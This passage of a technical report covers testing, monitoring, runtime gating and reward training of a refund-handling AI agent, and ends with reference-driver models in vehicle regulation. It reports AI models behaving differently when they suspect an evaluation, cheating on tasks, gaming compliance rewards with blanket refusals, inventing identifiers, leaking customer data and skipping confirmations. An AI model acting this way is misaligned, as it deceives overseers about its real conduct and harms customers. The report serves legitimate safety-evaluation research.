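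The shop can also repeat a small test every day. *GardenBench* (2026) costs less than $50 to run, so that its developers can send a model the same prompts daily and notice when the answers change. Suppose the shop makes 20 independent runs a day. If an update raises the violation rate to 5 per cent, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one violation on the first day. If the rate rises to only 1 per cent, the daily chance is 18 per cent, and the first violation appears after about five days on average.

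## Choosing tests and learning a model of the agent

Three hundred runs without a violation are weak evidence if every simulated customer asks for a small refund and qualifies for it. The reference model defines which calls are forbidden in each state, so a tester can use it to find harder situations.

### Deriving tests from the refund model

Take an order that cost $300. Suppose the customer asked in time, the supervisor only ever approves the full $300, and the agent pays either $150 or $300 at once. The rules then depend on three facts: whether the customer passed the identity check, whether the supervisor approved, and how much the shop has paid. These facts have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and an agent that follows the rules can reach seven of them:

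| Identity checked | Approved | Paid | Forbidden calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $0 | Open order, pay $150, pay $300 |
| No | Yes | $0 | Open order, pay $150, pay $300 |
| Yes | No | $0 | Pay $300 |
| Yes | No | $150 | Pay $150, pay $300 |
| Yes | Yes | $0 | None |
| Yes | Yes | $150 | Pay $300 |
| Yes | Yes | $300 | Pay $150, pay $300 |

Testers usually try to cover every state and then every transition between states. Nine transitions change the state here, and three runs cover them all. In the first run, the agent gets the approval, checks the customer's identity and pays $300. In the second, it checks identity, gets the approval and pays $150 twice. In the third, it checks identity, pays $150, gets the approval and pays the other $150.

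A chip tester can execute those steps directly, but a tester of the refund agent controls only the customer's messages, the tool results and the supervisor's answers. An agent that always pays in one instalment will never visit the two states with $150 paid, yet it still conforms to the model. For an agent, transition coverage is therefore not a target but a measure of which parts of the model no run has used, as it was for the TCP specification.

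The tester can still tempt the agent to make a forbidden call. The table contains 12 such calls, and the tester can write a test for each in which the customer pushes for that call. Some of these tests need a preamble, a sequence of steps that brings the system into the required state. To reach the state with $150 paid and no approval, the customer could return one of two chairs, receive $150, and then complain about the other chair. The tester could also write the first payment directly into the database and the conversation history. This is quicker, but the agent then continues from a history that it might never have produced.

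Mistakes about limits are easiest to expose at the limit itself:

| Condition | Just allowed | Just forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day limit | Request on day 30 | Request on day 31 |
| Amount above zero | $1 | $0 |
| Price limit, $80 order | $80 | $81 |
| Limit without approval | $200 | $201 |
| Limit with $250 approved | $250 | $251 |

If the shop pays in cents, $200.01 tests the $200 limit more precisely than $201. The allowed cases matter as much as the forbidden ones because they catch an agent that refuses refunds it should pay. Each forbidden case should break only one condition. If a customer asks for $250 on day 31 without supervisor approval, an agent that has misread the 30-day limit may still refuse the refund because approval is missing, which would hide the error.

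These ten cases bring the total to 22 tests, or 6,600 runs at 300 runs each. The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the model. Two such orders have 7 × 7 = 49 combined states, and three have 343. Having more than one order also allows new mistakes, such as using the approval for one order to pay for another.

### One event, many wordings

Tests that cover the whole model don't cover every way a customer can make a request. The model treats every request for $250 as the same event, but the agent's response may depend on the wording. A customer may ask politely, write in Spanish, mention a funeral or claim that the supervisor has already agreed. The model forbids the payment in all of these cases, but the agent might make it in only one. Testing ten wordings of each request would take 66,000 runs, and the list of wordings would still be incomplete.

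Some faults also appear only in the agent's words. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a customer asked a simulated retailer's agent for someone else's order and insisted it was their own. The agent refused, but revealed the real owner's user ID, city, state and ZIP code. The refund model would allow this message as an ordinary `reply`, which the agent may send at any time.

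### Active automata learning

A tester can also work in the opposite direction and infer a model from what the agent does. This may reveal states that the reference model lacks, such as one in which the agent has become more lenient after several complaints. The classic method is active automata learning, and its best-known algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It repeats three steps:

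1. The learner resets the system, sends a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. This is a query.
2. It builds a hypothesis, a state machine that explains the answers so far. Two histories lead to the same state if the system has responded identically to everything the learner tried after them.
3. It looks for a counterexample, a sequence on which the system and the hypothesis differ. If it finds one, it uses it to split a state and returns to the first step.

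Suppose the learner can send the refund agent two inputs, `id` (the customer proves their identity) and `ask` (the customer requests $80). At the start, the agent responds to `ask` by requesting identification, but after `id` it responds by paying. The agent must therefore be in different states before and after `id`, so the learner's first hypothesis has two states.

Angluin's algorithm assumes a teacher who knows whether the hypothesis is correct. Nobody knows this about an agent, so a tester has to search for counterexamples by running more sequences. Suppose the agent pays an unidentified customer only after ten requests in a row. With five possible inputs, only one of the 9,765,625 sequences of ten inputs would expose this.

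Randomness causes further trouble because the learner treats a different answer as a different state. If the agent gives its usual answer 99 per cent of the time, it has a 0.7 per cent chance of doing so in all of 500 queries. The learner could repeat each query and keep the most common answer, but this would discard the rare violations that the tester wants to find, such as one that occurs in 2 per cent of runs.

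Long memory is a more basic problem. Different histories must lead to the same state, or the learned model never stops growing. A language model reads the whole conversation, so any earlier remark could affect what it does next. The tester has to decide which details to ignore, and the learned model is accurate only if those details don't affect the agent's behaviour. If the agent remembers customers between conversations, it is also hard to reset the system for the next query.

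### AgentEval mines a graph from conversations

Lin and colleagues' tool, AgentEval, builds a model of the agent from a few conversations. It has access only to the chat, not to the agent's instructions, tool calls or database. The model is rougher than one built by active learning, which they don't use because a conversational agent doesn't answer the queries that active learning needs.

AgentEval normally begins with 12 conversations of up to six turns each. It uses one to ask what the agent can do, two to complete an ordinary task, and one to repeat an earlier request and see if the agent handles it the same way. A language model plans the other eight to explore behaviour that the earlier ones missed. The model then labels each of the agent's replies with an activity, so that "What is your reservation code?" and a request for the booking reference count as the same activity. An ordinary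 program makes each activity a node in a graph and connects two nodes when one activity directly followed the other. The graph for an airline's agent had 46 activities and 54 connections.

The tool goes through the nodes a few at a time and has the language model write up to 50 boundary tests. Each test repeats any steps needed to reach a node and then changes something. For example, the customer may say "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. A judge model reads the conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

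Lin and colleagues tested four customer-service agents from τ³-bench, the successor of τ²-bench, and compared AgentEval with simpler ways to write boundary tests. Another language model, with access to the agents' code, counted how many different boundaries the tests covered, and the researchers checked by hand whether the apparent faults were real. Adding up their averages for the four agents gives these totals for each repetition of the experiment:

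| How the tool chose tests | Boundaries covered | Runs that revealed a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a random turn of a recorded conversation | 127.0 | 7.8 |
| Read the recorded conversations | 149.8 | 6.4 |
| Also read a summary of the graph | 150.8 | 4.2 |
| Also went through the graph's nodes (AgentEval) | 169.8 | 8.6 |

The graph clearly helped spread the tests over more boundaries. There is little evidence that it helped find more faults, since changing random turns found almost as many. The fault counts were all small and varied between repetitions.

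Some of the faults were serious. The airline's agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the bank's agent read out a debit card's stored expiry date and security code to a customer who had entered them wrongly. But the researchers confirmed only 43 of the 81 boundary-test runs that the second language model had labelled as real faults. The reported false-alarm rates of 3 to 7 per cent are based on the same labels, so they are probably too low.

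The researchers also planted faults in the agents. AgentEval detected an average of 28 of 32 faulty instructions but only 17 of 29 faulty tools. Sometimes the agent worked out the correct value despite the faulty tool, or noticed the error and handed the customer to a person. A tool that silently changed the amount of a refund would leave no sign in the chat. The refund shop can avoid this limitation because it has its own logs.

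### ProbGuard learns how often an agent moves between states

AgentEval's graph records how often one activity followed another, but the tool doesn't use these counts for prediction. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) turns such counts into a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to any other. A person first chooses the facts that define a state, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17 per cent.

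A transition that never occurred in the recorded runs may still be possible. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every transition that makes sense:

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the number of moves from $i$ to any state, and $k_i$ is the number of states that could follow $i$. If three states could follow $i$ and one of them never did in 184 moves from $i$, its estimated probability is 1/187, about 0.5 per cent.

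While the agent runs, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. Without intervention, a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6 per cent of tasks and completed 59.4 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, stopping the agent reduced the unsafe share to 2.6 per cent, but also reduced the completed share to 10.4 per cent. Warning the agent in its prompt worked better overall: it behaved unsafely in 14.1 per cent of tasks and completed 47.7 per cent.

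Wang and colleagues also tried ProbGuard on a driving simulator without a language model. ProbGuard gave its longest warning, 38.7 seconds before a collision, at a threshold of 70 per cent, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive at that threshold. At 30 per cent it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before a collision.

They learned each chain from only 30 runs, although their own formula for a reliable model of the household tasks requires between 530 and about 100,000. More runs wouldn't fix the main weakness, which is the assumption that the next move depends only on the current state. Suppose the refund agent pays $250 without approval after 1 per cent of first requests, but after 20 per cent of requests that follow three refusals. If nine in ten requests are first requests and the rest follow three refusals, the chain's rate will be 2.9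 per cent, which is wrong for both groups. The tester can add the number of refusals to the state, but only if they already suspect that it matters.

A chain of this kind can still help a tester plan. If only one run in 200 reaches the state with $150 paid and no approval, the tester should use a preamble to get there instead of waiting for it to happen by chance.

### Why a learned model can't replace the reference

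A model learned from an agent includes the agent's mistakes. If the refund agent never asks a supervisor for approval, its graph has no approval step, and a reader can't tell from the graph that one is missing. AgentEval's functional tests, which repeat tasks the agent has already completed, have the same problem. If the agent quoted a wrong price in the first conversations, the test checks later runs against that price. Lin and colleagues therefore use the graph only to guide tests and rely on the judge model for the verdict. ProbGuard needs an expert to define which states are unsafe.

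The learned graph and the reference model are most useful together. The shop can map the graph's activities to the reference model's events and look for paths that the reference model forbids. It then has to try each path on the agent, because the graph may join steps from different conversations into a path that no conversation followed.

### When the agent recognises the test

All these methods assume that the agent treats a test like real work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases when AISI tested it. If the refund agent did the same, it would have had no such suspicion in only 12 of its 300 clean runs. In the worst case, where the agent follows the rules only because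 it suspects a test, the other 288 runs would be no evidence of how it treats real customers, and the 12 would rule out only violation rates above 22 per cent.

The worst case may be far from the truth. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even a model that believes it is being tested can behave as usual. An ordinary refund request may also arouse less suspicion than an alignment evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

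*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, improving them if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was wrong.

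A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted the model to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task. The line also suggested what the benchmark measured, so the result may be another effect of knowing a test's purpose.

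To correct its test results, a shop therefore has to measure how the agent's behaviour differs between tests and real refunds, rather than assume that real behaviour is always worse. For example, it can run the same checker on tests and on comparable real refunds. It can also make its tests harder to recognise. Tests at the limits are easy to spot, because few real customers ask for exactly $201, and a series of requests on days 30 and 31 looks artificial to an agent that can see earlier cases.

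*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that starts with real conversations, with identifying details removed, partly to reduce this problem. The refund shop could take a real request made 12 days after delivery and move the delivery date earlier, so that the request falls on day 31. It would also have to change every message that mentions the date, because a customer writing "it came last week" about a month-old delivery could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

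## Using the model to block actions and to train agents

Tests estimate how often the refund agent will pay without approval, but they don't prevent it. The shop can prevent it by using the same reference model for runtime enforcement. A software gate between the agent and its tools adds each proposed call to the trace so far and evaluates the call's precondition before the tool runs.

In the earlier example of order B208, the agent paid $150 and then another $100 without approval, and the model marked the second payment as a violation. A gate blocks the second payment, so `paid` stays at 150. It also returns the failed condition to the agent, which can ask the supervisor for approval. The shop should log the blocked call, because it shows what the agent would have done without the gate.

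Errors in the model matter more here than in a test, because a false alarm at the gate denies a customer their money instead of just taking up a reviewer's time. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures how many correct actions a gate admits and how many of the admitted actions silently go wrong.

### Rules that an unfinished trace can break

A gate can enforce a rule only if an unfinished trace can break it for good. *AgentLTL*, which uses one set of rules to score, restrict and train agents, defines a rule $\kappa$ as enforceable if

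$$\exists \tau\ \forall \tau' :\ \tau \cdot \tau' \not\models \kappa$$

Here $\tau$ is the trace so far, $\tau'$ is any continuation, and $\not\models$ means that the combined trace doesn't satisfy the rule.

"Approval before refund" meets this condition, so the gate can block an unapproved payment of $250. "Every refused customer gets an explanation" doesn't meet it, because the agent could still give the explanation later, as with the duty to pay eventually. AgentLTL checks such rules after the run has ended, when the customer may already have left.

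The shop can enforce part of this duty by making it a precondition for other actions. For example, the gate could block the agent from closing the case or opening another order until it has sent the explanation. But a gate can't make the agent act, so an agent that simply stopped would still leave the customer without an explanation. It works better to change the tool so that the agent can refuse a customer only through a `send_refusal` call that requires a reason.

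### AgentLTL's rules and score

A rule in AgentLTL can refer to which tools the agent called, in what order, how often, and with which arguments and results. Temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually" combine these conditions, and quantifiers apply a rule to every value of some kind in the trace, such as every order number. Developers can add their own functions for anything else, such as a running total of refunds.

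The ready-made statement `Before(ask_supervisor, pay_refund)` compares only the first call to each tool, so one approval would cover every later refund. It is also false if either call is missing, so an agent that rightly paid no refund would fail the check.

Each rule $\kappa_i$ has a weight $w_i$. If $V$ is the set of rules that a trace breaks, its compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

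Suppose the shop gives a weight of 4 to the identity check, 4 to the approval, 3 to the price limit and 1 to stating a reason for a refusal. An agent that pays $250 without approval scores $1 - 4/12 = 0.67$. It would get the same score for doing so five times, because the score depends on whether the agent broke each rule, not how often. It also gets full credit for stating a reason for a refusal, although it refused nobody.

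The paper's benchmark has 12 kinds of task in which an agent must follow a written procedure with loops and branches. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names such as `tool_a`. A program computes one correct run for each task and derives the rules from that run. Rule weights range from 4 for the overall order of calls to 1 for exact arguments.

Seven models did these tasks with no gate, with warnings and with termination. With warnings, the gate blocks a violating call, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. With termination, the gate blocks the repeated call too, and the run ends after three violations of the same rule.

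| Model | Compliance, no gate | With warnings | With termination | Correct answers (%), no gate | With warnings | With termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8 | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6 | 78.6 | 32.5 |
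| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4 | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 59.7 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. The agents insisted on only 2.4 per cent of blocked calls, but even that would be too many for the refund shop, where an agent could pay $250 without approval by making the same call twice. According to the paper's text, termination was the worst setting for four models, but its figures show that it was worst for three when measured by compliance and five when measured by correct answers.

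The effect on correct answers was worse than on compliance. Warnings raised the share of correct answers for two models and lowered it for five. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost the most. Without a gate, it had answered 94.4 per cent of tasks correctly but passed only 15.3 per cent of the checks on the overall order of calls. The researchers have no general explanation for when enforcement helps. It may sometimes hurt because rules derived from a single correct run also forbid harmless changes of order, which a loose specification would allow. The researchers also warn that stopping a run can do damage. For example, an agent stopped after paying a refund but before recording it would leave the shop's books wrong.

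### Agent-C, Sapien and Soteria

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks tool calls as the language model generates them. Once the model has written a tool's name and arguments, Agent-C uses a solver to determine whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, it discards the call and has the model write another. It can restart an open-weight model from the beginning of the tool's name, but it has to resend the whole prompt to a commercial model. If the retries run out, the agent gets an error message and no tool runs.

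Checking all the rules together can catch a conflict before the agent breaks any of them. Suppose every refused customer must get an explanation, and the agent may not write to a customer after closing the case. If the agent refuses a customer and closes the case without having explained why, it hasn't yet broken either rule, but it can no longer follow both. Agent-C would block the closing, while AgentLTL would allow it because it checks each rule separately.

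Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never allows a call that makes compliance impossible, and that every run that ends normally has fulfilled its duties. If the agent tries to finish with a duty outstanding, the run ends in an error state. The customer still has no explanation, but the shop knows it is missing. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If two copies of the refund agent each proposed $150 on the same order at the same moment, both calls would pass because neither refund had been paid yet. To prevent this, the shop would have to make the check and the payment a single step.

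The refund shop has a fixed policy, but a personal assistant gets a different task each time. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model's only inputs are the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker can't influence it through an email or web page. The policy is a pattern of permitted calls. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent has to read the invoices first, and may then pay only Acme, and only an amount on an invoice. A judge model checks conditions that code can't, such as whether an email summarises a document faithfully. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks listed on a web page, the policy leaves a gap that Sapien fills once the agent has fetched the page.

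Sapien assumes that the generated policy reflects what the user wants, that the tools behave as documented, and that no call can bypass the gate. It doesn't enforce duties, so an attacker who persuades the agent to stop working breaks no rule. To measure its security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely and could fool every judge model. The policies still ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, and 62 to 85 per cent on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks in applications such as GitHub and Google Workspace. A plain list of permitted tools ruled out 83 to 87 per cent on AgentDojo and 22 to 35 per cent on Toolathlon. Most of the remaining attacks worked through what the agent wrote, such as a false statement in a report.

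*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent makes its first call. The agent writes the plan as a graph of steps with conditions for moving between them, and Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks every path through it. Each call must meet its precondition, the plan must never get stuck, and the whole path must obey the policy. For example, an airline forbids cancelling a reservation after the passenger has flown part of it. The verifier rejects a plan that cancels without checking this, and the agent gets eight attempts to repair it. If no plan passes completely, the agent uses the best partly verified one. A gate also checks each call during the run, because the agent may depart from its plan.

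A plan contains the future steps, so the verifier can also check duties. In one benchmark, the agent must read every file back after writing it, and the verifier rejects any plan with a path that skips this step. It could also reject a refund plan in which some path refuses the customer and ends without an explanation. The agent could still stop partway through a plan, so Soteria also checks for unmet duties at the end.

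In tests by He et al., Soteria had no violations in 207 tasks with any of the four models. However, Soteria's own rules defined what counted as a violation, and the researchers corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The result shows that the gate enforces its rules, but it doesn't show that the rules match the written policy. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does.

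| | Agent-C | Sapien | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Each call, as the model writes it | Each call, before it runs | The plan, then each call |
| Source of the rules | Developers | A language model, for each task | A language model's draft, corrected by people |
| Duties | Checked when the agent tries to finish | Not covered | Checked in the plan and at the end |
| Tasks completed, without and with the system | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 71.8% and 75.2%; GPT-5: 66.1% and 70.6% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 AgentDojo tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, within the rules: 52.0% and 88.0% (airline), 46.5% and 90.4% (retail) |
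| Cost | Repeated prompts after a blocked call | 679 seconds per Toolathlon task instead of 548 | Claude Opus 4.6: $0.80 per airline task instead of $0.32 |

Checking a call against fixed rules is fast. In Sapien, it takes less than a millisecond, and most of the delay comes from writing the policy. Soteria costs more in conversations because the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cost less than an agent without a gate. With Claude Opus 4.6, it cost $0.43 per task instead of $0.97.

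### The verifier tax

Dantas and colleagues report a much more discouraging result, known as the verifier tax. In one study, when 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, agents safely completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks in most settings. They give this finding their lowest certainty rating and note that nobody has replicated it.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran the original experiment on τ-bench with two small open models, GLM-4-9B from 2024 and GPT-OSS-20B from 2025. The verifier was the same language model that played the agent, rather than a program. With the rules in its prompt, it checked each proposed call and accepted or rejected it. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of runs.

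| Share of tasks (%) | Complete, no verifier | Complete, with verifier | Safe and complete, no verifier | Safe and complete, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

These models almost never completed a task safely even without the verifier, and adding it hardly changed how many tasks they completed, so blocking does not explain the low figures. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for runs with neither. The agents did use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the verifier, though some of those went into a separate planning step.

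The 94 per cent figure comes from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the retail tasks. A separate audit program detected made-up identifiers in 93.7 per cent of the same model's retail runs. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, and the test system accepted the lookup. The 94 per cent probably covers only the violations that the verifier detected, because blocking that share of calls with made-up identifiers would have produced far more rejections than the study recorded. A program could catch these identifiers by checking that each one appears in an earlier message or tool result, and Sah and colleagues recommend a similar check.

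By contrast, Agent-C and Soteria both increased the number of tasks completed on customer-service benchmarks. One reason a gate can help, according to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), is that it may block a call that would have silently corrupted the final database.

Whether an agent recovers from a refusal depends on the model and the task. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly all its tasks under plain blocking, while some other models needed guidance towards a permitted alternative. In Sapien's tests on Toolathlon, the agent got past 84 per cent of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31 per cent of refusals were followed by an allowed call, mostly because the gate had refused the one action the task required. *LEANGUARD* (2026) repairs the refused call by looking for an edit that preserves the user's intent and proving that the rules allow the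 edited call. For the refund agent, such a repair might reduce an $81 refund on an $80 order to $80.

None of these results replicates the original experiment, because the models, rules and tasks differ. Enforcement can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On Soteria's Toolathlon tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent without a gate and 18.6 per cent with Soteria, but the share it completed without a violation rose from 11.6 to 18.6 per cent.

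### Training on the compliance score

A gate leaves the agent's tendencies unchanged, but the compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. The AgentLTL researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, on 300 short tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, and training made it more likely to act as it had in the attempts with above-average rewards. The reward was

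$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,A + 0.25\,e^{-d}$$

$A$ is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. $d$ measures how many edits would turn the agent's trace into the correct one.

The researchers then tested the model on 39 tasks with two patterns it had never practised. Correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent, and compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. Accuracy rose by the same 38.5 points on familiar patterns with new tool names, so the model had learned more than particular sequences of names. On the full benchmark, it used 9.1 calls per task instead of 50.5 and got far more answers right. However, the experiment covered only one small model doing arithmetic. Half of the reward came from the answer and the correct trace, so the experiment doesn't show how much the compliance score contributed by itself.

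An agent may also earn such a reward without behaving as the shop wants. A refund agent that politely refused every request would score perfectly on the shop's four rules. AgentLTL reduces this risk by requiring particular calls and rewarding correct answers. All three parts of the reward rose together during training, which suggests that the agent didn't just learn to do nothing.

The score still sometimes favoured the wrong behaviour. On one task with nested loops, which had only seven test cases, the untrained model scored 0.956 for compliance without running the loops, because its short traces broke few rules. After training, it attempted the loops but got them wrong, and its score fell to 0.560. In another experiment, a rule required every file or function named in an answer to appear in a file the agent had read. When the prompt told two larger models to follow this rule strictly, most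 of the additional passing answers were refusals, which passed because they contained no names to check.

A weighted sum also allows an agent to make up for breaking one rule by succeeding elsewhere. Suppose the shop trains its agent with $0.5\,C + 0.25\,A$, where $A$ is 1 if the customer gets the $250 they are due and 0 otherwise. With the shop's weights, the possible rewards are:

| Behaviour | Reward |
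|---|---|
| Gets approval and pays | 0.75 |
| Pays without approval | 0.58 |
| Stops before paying | 0.50 |

The correct run gets the highest reward, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to ask for approval gets a higher reward for paying without it than for stopping. The shop could withhold the reward from any trace that breaks a hard rule. Early in training, though, nearly every attempt might break one, leaving the agent little to learn from. *SiLR* (2026), which studies agents that operate systems such as power grids, proves a related limit, that no single number can safely replace a comparison of several safety measures.

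During training, an agent can also learn to exploit mistakes in the reference model or the event mapping. If the mapping treats every completed identity check as a pass, the agent earns the full reward for paying people who failed the check, and its score rises the more often it does this. The shop can't detect this with the score it used for training. It needs traces that people have reviewed against the raw logs, and it should keep some of those traces out of training.

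## Reference drivers in the regulation of automated vehicles

The refund model defines which calls an agent may make. Regulators of automated cars, whose software is partly learned from data, use another kind of executable model, a simulated human driver. If the simulated driver avoids a crash in a dangerous situation, the automated car has to avoid it too.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the best-known example of a reference driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without continuous input from the driver, originally at up to 60 km/h and now at up to 130 km/h. These systems must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision is preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it, and an annex describes that driver precisely enough to simulate.

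### One cut-in, step by step

In a cut-in, a car from the next lane suddenly moves in front of the automated car. The model's inputs are the speeds of both cars, the gap between them, and the other car's sideways position. The simulated driver never steers, and reacts in four steps:

1. Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane.
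2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

If the simulated driver still hits the other car, the cut-in is unpreventable.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a car in the next lane at 10 m/s. The other car starts to move across at a steady 1 m/s, with 1.6 m between the sides of the two cars. Once the other car leaves its normal zone, the gap ahead shrinks by 11.5 m in the 1.15 seconds before the driver brakes, and by another 5.5 m while the braking builds up. The closing speed is then 7.7 m/s, and full braking needs another $7.7^2/(2 \times 7.6) = 3.9$ m to remove it. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m. The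 cut-in is preventable if the gap is 25 m, but unpreventable if it is 18 m, because the driver then hits the other car at a closing speed of about 24 km/h.

The regulation also contains a separate formula for cut-ins, which assumes a faster reaction and gentler braking. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever

$$\mathit{TTC} > \frac{v_{\mathrm{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

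Here $\mathit{TTC}$ is the time to collision, in seconds, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, and $v_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is the closing speed in m/s. In the example, the limit is 1.18 seconds. If the marking is halfway between the cars, a gap of 20 m shrinks to about 12.8 m by the time the wheel reaches that point, so the time to collision is 1.28 seconds. This is above the limit, so under the formula the automated car must avoid the collision, although the simulated driver can't.

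### Drivers that anticipate

Two other models brake before the danger is acute. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, is a set of rules meant to keep an automated car from ever causing an accident. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) presents it as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. Under RSS, a car must react when both its sideways distance and its distance ahead are too small.

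The Fuzzy Safety Model comes from the European Commission's research centre, and the current regulation includes it as a second reference driver. It first predicts whether the other car will cross its path. It then computes two numbers between 0 and 1. $\mathit{PFS}$ rises when the gap would be too small if the other car braked hard, and $\mathit{CFS}$ rises when a collision is close even if the other car keeps its speed. The braking, in m/s², is

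$$b = \begin{cases} 4 + 2\,\mathit{CFS} & \text{if } \mathit{CFS} > 0 \\ 4\,\mathit{PFS} & \text{if } \mathit{CFS} = 0 \end{cases}$$

In the example with a gap of 18 m, this driver reacts as soon as the other car moves sideways and starts braking when the gap is still about 14 m, so even comfortable braking of 4 m/s² is just enough to avoid the collision. The first driver doesn't brake until the gap is 6.5 m.

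| Gap when the other car leaves its normal zone | First driver model | Formula | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Preventable | Preventable | Preventable |
| 20 m | Unpreventable | Preventable | Preventable |
| 18 m | Unpreventable | Unpreventable | Preventable |

All three methods are in the same regulation, which allows guidance from either driver model, so the choice of model can determine whether a crash counts against the automated car.

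Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared all four methods on drone recordings of German motorways. They selected 99 severe cut-ins, all of which the human drivers had handled without a crash. They also selected 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes, so any braking by a model was unnecessary.

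| Method | Survived cut-ins classed as unpreventable | Pairs with unnecessary braking |
|---|---|---|
| First driver model | 9 | 3 |
| Formula | 14 | 0 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins that the first driver model or the formula classified as unpreventable, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². Mattas and colleagues conclude that those drivers saw the danger coming and slowed down early, which neither method can do. The current driver model might do slightly better than the table indicates, because the tested version waited for the other car to move another 0.72 m sideways. That takes longer than the current model's wait of 0.4 seconds unless the car is moving sideways at 1.8 m/s or more.

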